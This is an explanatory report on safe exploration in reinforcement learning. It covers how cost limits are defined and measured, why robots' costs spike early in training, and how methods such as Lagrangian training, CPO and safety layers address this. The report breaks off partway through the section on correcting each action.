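# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: early cost spikes and the effect of a trained starting policy

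## What safe exploration means and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping harm below a chosen limit while the agent learns. The agent has to try actions to find out which ones are bad, and outside a simulator a bad action can injure a bystander or wreck the machine. The harm often happens early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid it. Researchers disagree about whether safety should come from constraints on the learning algorithm, earlier training on another task or in a simulator, a starting policy built to adapt quickly, or a rule that permits only actions already known to be safe.

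### A robot among hazards

In one example, a small robot on a flat floor can turn and drive forwards or backwards. One circle on the floor is the goal, and several others are hazards that the robot should stay out of.

The robot's *state* at any moment here covers its position and speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. It takes an *action*, such as a slight turn to the left. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is positive when it has moved closer to the goal. An *episode* is one run of fixed length, say 1,000 steps, after which the circles move to new random places and the robot begins again.

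In each round of learning, the robot drives for a batch of episodes under its current policy, and then the algorithm makes a *policy update*, changing the network's parameters so that actions that turned out well become more probable. The policy also has to keep some randomness, because the robot collects no data on actions it never takes. *Exploration* means trying actions that do not yet look best in order to learn from them.

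The example comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained such a robot for ten million steps in batches of 30 episodes. With one policy update per batch, the robot uses about 330 policies during training.

### Why cost stands apart from reward

If reward counts only progress towards the goal, the robot learns to drive straight through the hazards, because that is the shortest way. The usual remedy is a second number, the *cost*: 1 for every step that the robot spends inside a hazard, 0 otherwise. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in an episode, averaged over many episodes, and J_c(π) for the total cost, averaged the same way. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is then the problem

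maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the *cost limit*, a figure that a person chooses. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, which lets the robot spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards on average. Notation varies from paper to paper. Some authors give later steps less weight than earlier ones, and Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, turn the sign around and require a constraint value of at least zero.

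A designer could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the environments, illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

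Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance from a desired level of safety. With a small penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with a severe one it may learn nothing at all. A fixed penalty also doesn't ensure safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, which a limit expresses directly: once the robot is within the limit, spending even less time in hazards has little further value.

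Some experimental evidence supports this. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. An agent that had cost subtracted from its reward ended within the limit in 50 per cent of cases. An agent with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, did so in 96 per cent, though it gave up a good deal of reward. However, an explicit limit does not by itself guarantee that an agent will stay within it, since a method that adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations did so in only 25 per cent of cases.

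A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can do as much damage as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost function carries over between tasks better than a reward does. For example, a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building.

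The limit also applies only to an average. A policy that avoids hazards in nine of every ten episodes but spends 200 steps in them in the other has an expected cost of 20, so it counts as safe. If even one bad episode is unacceptable, a stricter constraint can limit the probability of a high-cost episode, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the cost at each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the per-step limit, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. Most experimental work limits only the expected total cost.

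### A safe result and a safe way there

A CMDP constrains the policy that training should end with, but not the policies before it. According to Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general is that safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe as well. In Ni and Kamgarpour's formal definition, an algorithm that produces the policies π_1, π_2, …, π_K ensures safe exploration if every π_k is feasible, which in the notation used here means J_c(π_k) ≤ d.

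The definition treats reward and cost differently. A robot may perform poorly while it learns, for example by taking a long route, but it must stay within the cost limit in every episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this contrast the crux of the subject in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Many well-known algorithms for CMDPs do not meet the cost requirement because they are designed to be safe at convergence and may exceed the limit before then.

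The limit is hardest to satisfy at k = 1, when the robot has no data yet. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states that a learner that knows neither the costs nor how the environment responds cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed. Their guarantee requires a rough model of how the robot moves, a known bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that stays under the limit by some margin for every kind of motion the bound allows.

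One option is to accept a weaker guarantee. The algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* guarantees that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size shrinks towards zero as training gets longer. This guarantee would still hold if a robot did a great deal of harm in its first hundred episodes.

Safe exploration is sometimes unnecessary. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can learn without risking any real failure if it has an accurate simulator or a very large set of recorded data. But such simulators are rare for complicated machines, and a policy that keeps learning on the real robot will still meet situations outside the region where it is known to be safe.

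Much therefore depends on π_1. A *random start* is a policy with untrained parameters, so the robot's first drives are close to random motion. A *pretrained start* is a policy already trained on another task, in a simulator or on recorded data. Wendl and colleagues, for example, took a policy from a simulator and continued training it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. A *meta-learned start* is a policy trained on many tasks so that a few updates adapt it well to a new one.

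Comparisons between these starting policies depend on which costs are counted. In Ni and Kamgarpour's set-up, the many-task phase runs in a simulator and may violate the constraints freely, and exploration has to be safe only once the new task begins. A robot that hit many hazards in simulation but none on the real floor would therefore have a perfect safety record. Leaving out the earlier violations seems reasonable if that training was harmless, but much less so if it took place on physical machines.

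### From a problem statement to a benchmark

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration, which researchers had already studied for years, among five practical problems related to accidents in machine learning. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They pointed out that common exploration rules choose actions at random or value untried actions optimistically, without accounting for danger.

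Engineers had mostly handled the dangers of exploration by hard-coding safe responses, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when designers can list everything that might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues thought the list would be too long for an agent running a power grid. They described more general approaches, including learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation, and letting the agent explore only where it can recover from its worst action. They also asked for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm, but the dangers follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them.

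Before Safety Gym was released in 2019, papers used different environments and measures. Some authors compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues built 18 environments with dangers by combining three robots, three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of obstacles. They built nine more without dangers for debugging. The layout changes with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. They also ran ordinary algorithms without safety constraints, which earned high rewards by taking unsafe actions. This showed that pursuing reward alone does not lead to safe behaviour in these tasks. For each training run, they recommended reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step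 over all of training.

Later benchmarks use the same format on a larger scale. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) added robots, tasks and algorithms, and its main results give the trained policy's cost relative to the cost limit. CRAX runs on graphics processors at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. This speed allowed Tomilin and colleagues to train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat each experiment ten times.

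### Measures that can disagree

This report relies mainly on four measures. *Final cost* is the expected cost of the last policy. *Largest cost* is the highest expected cost of any policy used during training. *Summed violation* is the total amount by which episode costs exceeded the limit, with episodes within the limit counted as zero. *Cost rate* is the total cost during training, including costs within the limit, divided by the number of steps.

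The table below uses invented numbers. Two robots each train for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. For simplicity, every episode within a block of 100 has the same cost.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode, episodes 1–100 | 120 | 40 |
| Episodes 101–200 | 10 | 40 |
| Episodes 201–300 | 0 | 40 |
| Episodes 301–400 | 0 | 40 |
| Episodes 401–500 | 20 | 20 |
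| **Final cost** | 20 | 20 |
| **Largest cost** | 120 | 40 |
| **Summed violation** | 9,500 | 6,000 |
| **Cost rate** | 0.030 | 0.036 |

The two robots have the same final cost. Robot B never went far above the limit, so its largest cost and summed violation are both lower than Robot A's. Robot A has the lower cost rate because it spent 15,000 steps in hazards, compared with 18,000 for Robot B.

Which robot is safer depends on the kind of harm. Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. This is hard to dispute if every step in a hazard does the same damage, in which case Robot A is the safer learner. But if the limit marks how much the robot can absorb in one episode before something breaks, the relevant measure is the cost above that limit, and Robot B is safer.

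The cost rate can hide early spikes. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per episode was within the limit. But a robot with a cost of 125 per episode in the first block and none in the other four would also have a rate of 0.025. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) call this a cancellation of errors, in which good episodes offset bad ones, and they do not consider it safe in practice. Ray and colleagues themselves conceded that a much longer run can average away a bad beginning. Training the same robot for twice as long would probably lower its rate without undoing any of the early damage.

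Summed violation does not allow this trade. Tomilin and colleagues divide it by the length of training and by the limit d, which gives the average overshoot as a fraction of d: 0.76 for Robot A and 0.48 for Robot B. A value of zero means the agent never exceeded the limit, so this measure agrees with the formal definition of safe exploration. Wendl and colleagues test whether the largest cost is d or less, which also agrees with the definition. They estimate each policy's cost from a batch of 128 runs, and the maximum is sensitive to noise because one unlucky estimate can set it.

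Experiments also show a gap between final cost and cost earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four methods on a CRAX task in which a simulated two-legged body has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. The worst was a method that raises its penalty on cost as violations occur. Its excess over the limit, averaged over training, was larger than the limit itself.

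None of the four measures captures how harm clusters within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long stay in a hazard is worse than several brief touches at its edge, which at least teach the agent where the boundary lies. They measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. On one of their tasks, two algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the worst tenth of cases from the last third of training, the longest runs took up 20 per cent of the episode for one algorithm and 50 per cent for the other.

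The new measure can favor an algorithm that exceeds the cost limit. On three of the four simplest tasks in Eckel and colleagues' study, the best scores in later training went to an algorithm that drove straight through the hazard, because that route is short. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues say the measure has to be read together with the cost curve. They averaged over only three repetitions, so small differences mean little. They also found a related problem with cost per episode. A simulated hopping robot that falls over early collects little cost only because its episode ends early.

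The result also depends on when measurement starts. *CSPO* (2026) reports two useful measures, how often a method is in violation and how fast it returns to safety, but it counts violation frequency only after the first 30 per cent of training. Robot A would then have a violation frequency of zero, because its one block of violations was over by episode 100, while Robot B would be in violation 71 per cent of the time.

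## Why costs spike when an untrained policy starts to learn

When training starts from scratch, the robot moves at random, the network that predicts its future costs hasn't learned from any data, and the weight on cost is usually zero or close to it. Each can push cost above the limit early in training, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

### Costs before the first update

A randomly initialized policy contains no information about hazards, so the robot runs into them as often as its random motion takes it there. If hazards cover 5 per cent of the floor and random driving carries the robot evenly across it, the robot spends about 50 of its 1,000 steps per episode in hazards, twice the limit of 25. With batches of 30 episodes, as in the experiments of Ray and colleagues, it spends about 1,500 steps in hazards before the first policy update.

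A better update rule can't reduce this cost, because the robot incurs it before the first update. Smaller batches would make that update happen sooner, but with noisier estimates. Otherwise, the designer has to start with a different policy or block some actions before the robot takes them. Running the same algorithm from several starting policies can show how much early cost a different start removes.

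Some methods add to the early cost on purpose because they need data on danger before they can learn to avoid it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu et al., 2026) tests such a method on a simulated arm that plays air hockey and learns its safety constraints from experience. In the standard version, the arm first moves without constraints during a warm-up phase. A version without the warm-up learned faster and violated the constraints less, and the researchers attribute most of the safety gain to the shorter unconstrained phase. But that version also fixed a safety threshold that the standard version adjusts automatically, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

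### Cost estimates that come out too low

After the first batch, the algorithm has some data on cost, but a cost may come many steps after the action that led to it. Most algorithms therefore train a *cost critic*, a network that estimates the total future cost of taking an action in a given state. If the estimate for a dangerous action is too low, the policy update treats the action as safe and makes it more probable if it earns reward.

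Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this kind of error is a key cause of violations during training. Their explanation starts from how a critic learns. Training moves the estimate for an action towards a target, which consists of the cost of the current step plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. In the simplest version, used while cost is above the limit, the target is

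c + γ · min Q_C(s′, a′)

where c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, Q_C(s′, a′) is the estimated future cost of action a′ there, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later costs slightly less weight. The minimum runs over all the actions a′.

Taking the minimum of the estimates creates the bias. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, which averages 9. With ten actions, the average is almost 8. The target for the previous step then uses this low estimate, so the error spreads backwards from state to state.

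Robots usually have a continuous range of actions, and their algorithms don't explicitly take the minimum estimated cost over actions. But while cost is above the limit, the policy update has a similar effect, because it shifts the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, including those whose estimates are low by mistake. Gao and colleagues adapt an earlier result about overestimated rewards to show that this also leads to underestimated costs when updates are small enough.

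Noise can cause this bias at any stage of training, but the bias is probably worst in a new critic. Gao and colleagues remark that a randomly initialised critic is likely to start below the true value in high-cost regions. Costs in these tasks are never negative, and a new network typically outputs values near zero, so its estimates for dangerous states can be far too low but hardly too high.

To check for the bias in practice, Gao and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested one algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier and one that limits the size of each policy update. The critics in both algorithms consistently underestimated cost by a large margin in several environments.

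The proposed remedy, MICE, stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost and adds an artificial cost near them. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes the artificial cost, c_I, which is larger the closer the match. The critic then learns from c + βc_I instead of c. β rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in episodes and falls when they are above. It also shrinks as training goes on, so that the critic can converge to the true cost.

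Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six repetitions. On four navigation tasks, it reduced violations and earned about as much reward as the alternatives, or more. On four running tasks with a speed limit, it had no violations during training. On two of the navigation tasks, they also tried a simpler correction, training two critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

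The effect of MICE seems to depend on where the extra cost falls, not just on how large it is. In an experiment with constant extra costs of 3, 5 and 15, the constants lowered reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. This is evidence against the idea that MICE works only because any extra cost makes the limit stricter.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the policy after an update, Gao and colleagues prove that

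J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d − I + √(2φ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here I is the expected total of the extra cost, and φ is a cap on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, a measure of how far apart their action probabilities are. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing the next action with the new policy. With the paper's settings, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140 minus I.

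MICE also can't prevent the robot's first entry into a hazard, because its memory starts empty. For areas such as autonomous driving, where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data.

### A weight on cost that starts at zero

Even a perfect critic makes no difference if cost has no weight in the policy update. An algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier λ trains the policy to maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). When λ = 0, the policy is trained on reward alone, so the robot starts learning the short route through the hazards. Tomilin and colleagues started λ at 0 in their Lagrangian methods, and Gao and colleagues at 0.001.

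After each batch, the algorithm updates the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where the learning rate η determines how quickly λ responds. Write λ* for the weight at which the best policy for J_r − λJ_c just meets the cost limit. The rule implies a minimum amount of excess cost on the way from zero to λ*.

Call max(0, J_c − d) the *overshoot* of an iteration, meaning one batch and the update that follows it. A single update raises λ by at most η times the overshoot, and an iteration within the limit can't raise it at all. If λ starts at zero, its value after any number of iterations is therefore at most η times the sum of the overshoots so far. To reach λ*, the algorithm needs

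sum of overshoots ≥ λ*/η

Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the policy's cost is 50 per episode, the multiplier's learning rate η is 0.01, and λ must rise from 0 to λ* = 1. The overshoot, summed over iterations, must then reach at least 1/0.01 = 100. Each iteration exceeds the limit by 25 and raises λ by 0.25, so λ reaches 1 after four iterations at double the limit. With 30 episodes per iteration, the robot spends 30 × 100 = 3,000 more steps in hazards than the limit allows.

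The total overshoot doesn't shrink if the policy improves along the way. Suppose cost falls in a straight line from 50 at λ = 0 to the limit of 25 at λ = 1. The overshoots are then 25, 18.75, 14.06 and so on, each three-quarters of the one before, and their sum approaches 100. The spike is lower in later iterations but lasts longer. An iteration below the limit can increase the total, because it lowers λ and more overshoot is then needed to raise it again.

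In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that the multiplier update is a form of *integral control*, a method from control engineering that responds to accumulated error rather than current error. In one experiment, cost and the multiplier rose and fell in waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and cost climbs again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the same alternation of violations and excessive caution to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy.

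Raising the multiplier's learning rate to η = 0.1 cuts the minimum overshoot in the example from 100 to 10. When Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of rates on a simulated four-legged robot, faster rates shrank the waves in cost and eventually removed them. But the robot also earned less reward, apparently because the multiplier swung between extremes and interrupted learning. Proofs that these algorithms converge also rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this implies many iterations that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

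The designer could start λ at λ*, which would reduce the minimum overshoot to zero. However, λ* is unknown before training and depends on arbitrary choices of scale. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ* becomes ten times as large, and so does the minimum overshoot at the same learning rate. Stooke and colleagues add that λ may drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimises the policy. A trained policy doesn't remove the problem. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that a multiplier of zero led to significant violations after pretraining.

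Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that adjusting the multiplier too abruptly causes further cost spikes. This happens because the cost of an early policy is usually far above the limit and the multiplier is adjusted to close the whole gap at once. Their method replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to d. Together with a correction for disturbances, this cut the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent. The method still permits some early violations by design, so it does not meet the definition of safe exploration. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

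### Harm that cannot be undone

The argument about λ*/η assumes that harm adds up. The robot enters a hazard, the algorithm records a cost, and the next policy is slightly more likely to avoid hazards. But if the harm destroys the robot or kills a bystander, training may end before the policy can improve.

If each step of random motion has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the robot's chance of surviving 100 steps, a tenth of one episode, is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To keep the chance of a fatal step below 1 per cent over a first batch of 30,000 steps, the risk per step would have to be no more than about one in three million.

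Better critics and faster multipliers don't help prevent a fatal first mistake, because both learn from bad outcomes that have already happened. A limit on average cost is also a poor definition of safety in this case. Some researchers instead call an agent safe if it can get back from every state it enters, so that all its mistakes are reversible. Ray and colleagues accept this as a good rule of thumb for some robots but object that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Under any definition, protection against a fatal first mistake has to come from knowledge the designer or the policy already has.

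### Violations in measured training curves

The CRAX benchmark gives some of the most detailed evidence on cost during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured four methods on the easiest level of its eight tasks, all with a limit of 25:

- PPOLag uses a Lagrange multiplier with the update rule above.
- PPOPID uses the multiplier rule of Stooke and colleagues, which also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast cost is changing.
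- P3O multiplies its penalty on cost by a fixed factor whenever cost is above the limit.
- FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the one before.

Cumulative violation is again the average overshoot during training, as a fraction of the limit. The table shows which methods went over the limit, alongside the final cost of PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Final cost of PPO | Methods over the limit during training |
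|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | Touching hazards while pushing a block to a goal | 227.7 | All four |
| Point Circle | Leaving a bounded area while driving in a circle | 45.0 | All four |
| Humanoid Velocity | Moving faster than a speed limit | 1,153.0 | All except FOCOPS |
| Point Goal | Entering hazards on the way to a goal | 100.4 | Not all noticeably |
| Reacher Reach | Moving an arm over hazards | 84.8 | Not all noticeably |
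| Spider Lift | Putting restricted feet on the floor | 59.5 | Not all noticeably |
| Humanoid Height | Rising above a low ceiling | 20.2 | None |
| Walker Pathway | Stepping into hazards, or falling | 15.0 | None |

P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. It also tended to earn reward soonest, which Tomilin and colleagues measured as the area under each method's reward curve, relative to the best final reward on the task. P3O averaged 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. P3O's cost penalty starts small and grows step by step, so early policies can increase reward even when that raises cost.

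The comparison between the two Lagrangian methods supports the lagging-multiplier explanation. PPOPID and PPOLag differ mainly in how the multiplier responds to cost, and PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either method exceeded the limit. This gap in cumulative violation barely shows in their final costs.

On Humanoid Velocity, the two-legged task from the previous section, the three methods that had exceeded the limit finished with costs of 19.3 (P3O), 14.3 (PPOPID) and 12.0 (PPOLag). P3O's large average overshoot doesn't show when the violations happened, because a cost of 275 during the first tenth of training, followed by no violations, gives the same average overshoot as a cost of 50 throughout. Establishing that a spike was early requires the cost curve over training.

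*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a clear early spike in cost. At the start of training, a simulated plant controller followed the demand for power closely and broke its temperature constraints. As the multipliers grew, it began to meet the constraints and followed demand only when it could do so without breaking them. One would expect this pattern when the weight on cost starts too low.

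### When an untrained policy is cheap

An untrained policy's cost can start low. A robot that barely moves, or falls over at once, can't break a speed limit. Its cost rises only when it becomes good enough at the task to exceed the limit.

The cost curve for Humanoid Velocity almost certainly has this shape. The episode ends if the body falls, and an untrained humanoid can't stay upright, let alone run. FOCOPS barely learned the task, so its results give a rough idea of an untrained policy's cost. It ended with a reward of 228 and a cost of 3.1, while PPO ended with 5,376 and 1,153. FOCOPS had still trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit, so this isn't a direct measurement of an untrained policy, but it does suggest that a body making little progress incurs little cost. On this task, cost would begin near zero, pass the limit as the robot learns to run, and fall once the penalty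 has grown large enough.

Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons among hazards and saw its cost rise towards the limit from below. When they made the multiplier respond to how fast cost was increasing, cost approached the limit more slowly and no longer overshot it. The multiplier can react this way only when cost is rising, and it reacts too late to prevent a violation if the first policy is already over the limit.

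The same point may explain why MICE had no violations on its running tasks. A slow, clumsy robot has a cost well below the limit of 25, so it can break the speed limit a few times in an episode without exceeding the cost limit. MICE could therefore fill its memory with unsafe states before the average cost reached the limit. It could not do this on a navigation task where random motion already exceeds the cost limit.

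The other CRAX tasks are harder to classify. Point Circle probably resembles Humanoid Velocity. Its easiest level has no hazards inside the boundary, and the reward for driving in a circle leads the robot across it, so much of the cost should appear only once the robot can circle well. In Point Push, random motion can hit hazards from the first step, but PPO's final cost of 228 shows that skilled pushing is dangerous too, so cost could start high and then rise. Tomilin and colleagues say violations occur on both tasks because the agent must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Point Goal and Reacher Reach also allow random contact with hazards, but the cumulative figures don't show how high their costs are early in training. Early costs seem lower on Spider Lift, since FOCOPS barely learned that task either and its final cost was 1.6.

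Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway show neither shape at the easiest level, because even PPO finished within the limit. Whether it does so depends on how strict the task is. At the next level of Humanoid Height, where the ceiling is lower, PPO's final cost was 52.1.

A low cost at the start can therefore be a sign that the policy lacks skill, so starting from a trained policy could lower or raise the early cost, depending on the task. If random motion hits hazards, a policy that can already steer could avoid much of that cost. On Humanoid Velocity, a policy that can already run but has never trained under a speed limit could start with a far higher cost than a random one.

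## Constraining the learning algorithm

One response to early harm is to build the cost limit into the training algorithm. This requires only a cost signal and a limit, whereas a pretrained or meta-learned starting policy requires other tasks, a simulator or recorded data. A constrained algorithm can therefore start from a random policy or from any trained one. The constraint also applies to every update, while a starting policy's initial safety may be lost as updates move the policy further from where it began.

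*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) considers an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. The arm could damage itself or harm people working nearby. Because the product is new, there may be no recorded data on assembling it and no simulator that matches it.

In practice, the methods that need the least in advance also offer the weakest protection early in training.

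### Lagrangian training

The multiplier rule from the previous section is one part of a loop:

1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The algorithm averages the episode costs to estimate J_c and updates the multiplier λ by that rule.
3. It trains a reward critic and a cost critic on the batch.
4. For each action taken, it estimates the *advantage*, meaning how much more reward (A_r) or cost (A_c) the action leads to than the policy's average from that state.
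5. It changes the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more probable.

The loop searches for a solution to

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

If J_c(π) exceeds d, a large enough λ makes this expression arbitrarily low, so the best policy must have J_c(π) ≤ d.

A penalty weight that adjusts itself is useful because a fixed one is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

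Lagrangian training guarantees at most that the policy is safe once training has converged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing this method with a hard safety filter, which checks every action before the robot takes it. Before the robot has incurred any cost, the multiplier λ stays at zero and the method has no effect on the policy.

Starting λ high is an obvious remedy. Achiam and colleagues found that an initial value of 1,000 kept a simple point-shaped robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. They also doubt that the protection would last. While the robot is clumsy, its costs are low, so λ falls, and the robot may then learn a dangerous skill faster than λ can rise again. In their Ant-Circle run, which started with λ at zero, cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then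 spiked before λ could rise enough to prevent it.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, avoids the lag by computing a new weight on cost from scratch at every update. To do this, it has to predict the cost of a policy that the robot has never run. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent successor, points out that nobody can calculate that cost exactly from the current policy's episodes. CPO uses an approximation:

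J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The states s come from the current policy π_k and the actions a from the candidate π. The approximation is accurate only if both policies visit nearly the same states, so CPO also limits the average KL divergence between the policies to a small number δ. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*.

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem directly, so CPO replaces the curves with simpler shapes near the current policy. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of reward, b the gradient of cost, and H a matrix that describes how quickly KL divergence grows in each direction. Each update then solves

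maximise gᵀx subject to J_c(π_k) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here gᵀx is the predicted gain in reward and bᵀx is the predicted change in cost. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the update may raise predicted cost by up to 5. If the current cost is 40, the update must lower it by at least 15. The algorithm then checks the proposed step against the sampled data and shortens it until the estimates satisfy the constraints.

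A step inside the trust region can cut predicted cost by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). If the policy is further above the limit than that, no such step can bring predicted cost down to the limit, so CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers predicted cost the most. A random policy that starts well above the limit may need several of these recovery steps, and the robot exceeds the limit throughout.

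For an exact solution of the update, before the simplification, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state. The last term is the same as in the bound for MICE in the previous section, so this bound is just as loose. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit, but only if the first policy is already within it. They did not use this version because its steps might be too small to be practical. So the full guarantee doesn't hold from any starting policy.

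Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) added a safety margin to make up for approximation errors. A learned model predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm counted this probability as extra cost. In experiments with a point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian baseline often corrected too much or too little. Most of the paper's cost curves show the cost including the safety margin, which CPO constrained, rather than the true cost.

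If the first batch contains no costs, b contains no information and the constraint has its full slack of d, so CPO also begins by maximising reward alone. This matters less for a robot that starts out clumsy and harmless, because its cost rises gradually as it gains skill, and the permitted increase shrinks as the cost approaches the limit.

### Correcting one action at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, aimed for no violations in any state during training. They had in mind machines such as data-centre cooling units, which must always keep the temperature below a threshold. A limit on expected cost per episode is too weak to ensure this, so they left the learning rule unchanged and added a *safety layer*, a short calculation that corrects each action before the machine carries it out.

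The layer relies on a *safety signal*, a measured quantity such as temperature or distance from a wall. A small network learns how the signal responds to actions, using the approximation

signal after the action ≈ z + g(s)ᵀa

where z is the current signal, a is the action (a list of numbers, one per control), and g(s) gives the effect of each control in state s. The layer then finds the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the predicted signal at or below its limit C. If only one constraint matters at a time, the answer is a formula:

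corrected action = a − λg(s), where λ = max(0, (z + g(s)ᵀa − C) / g(s)ᵀg(s))

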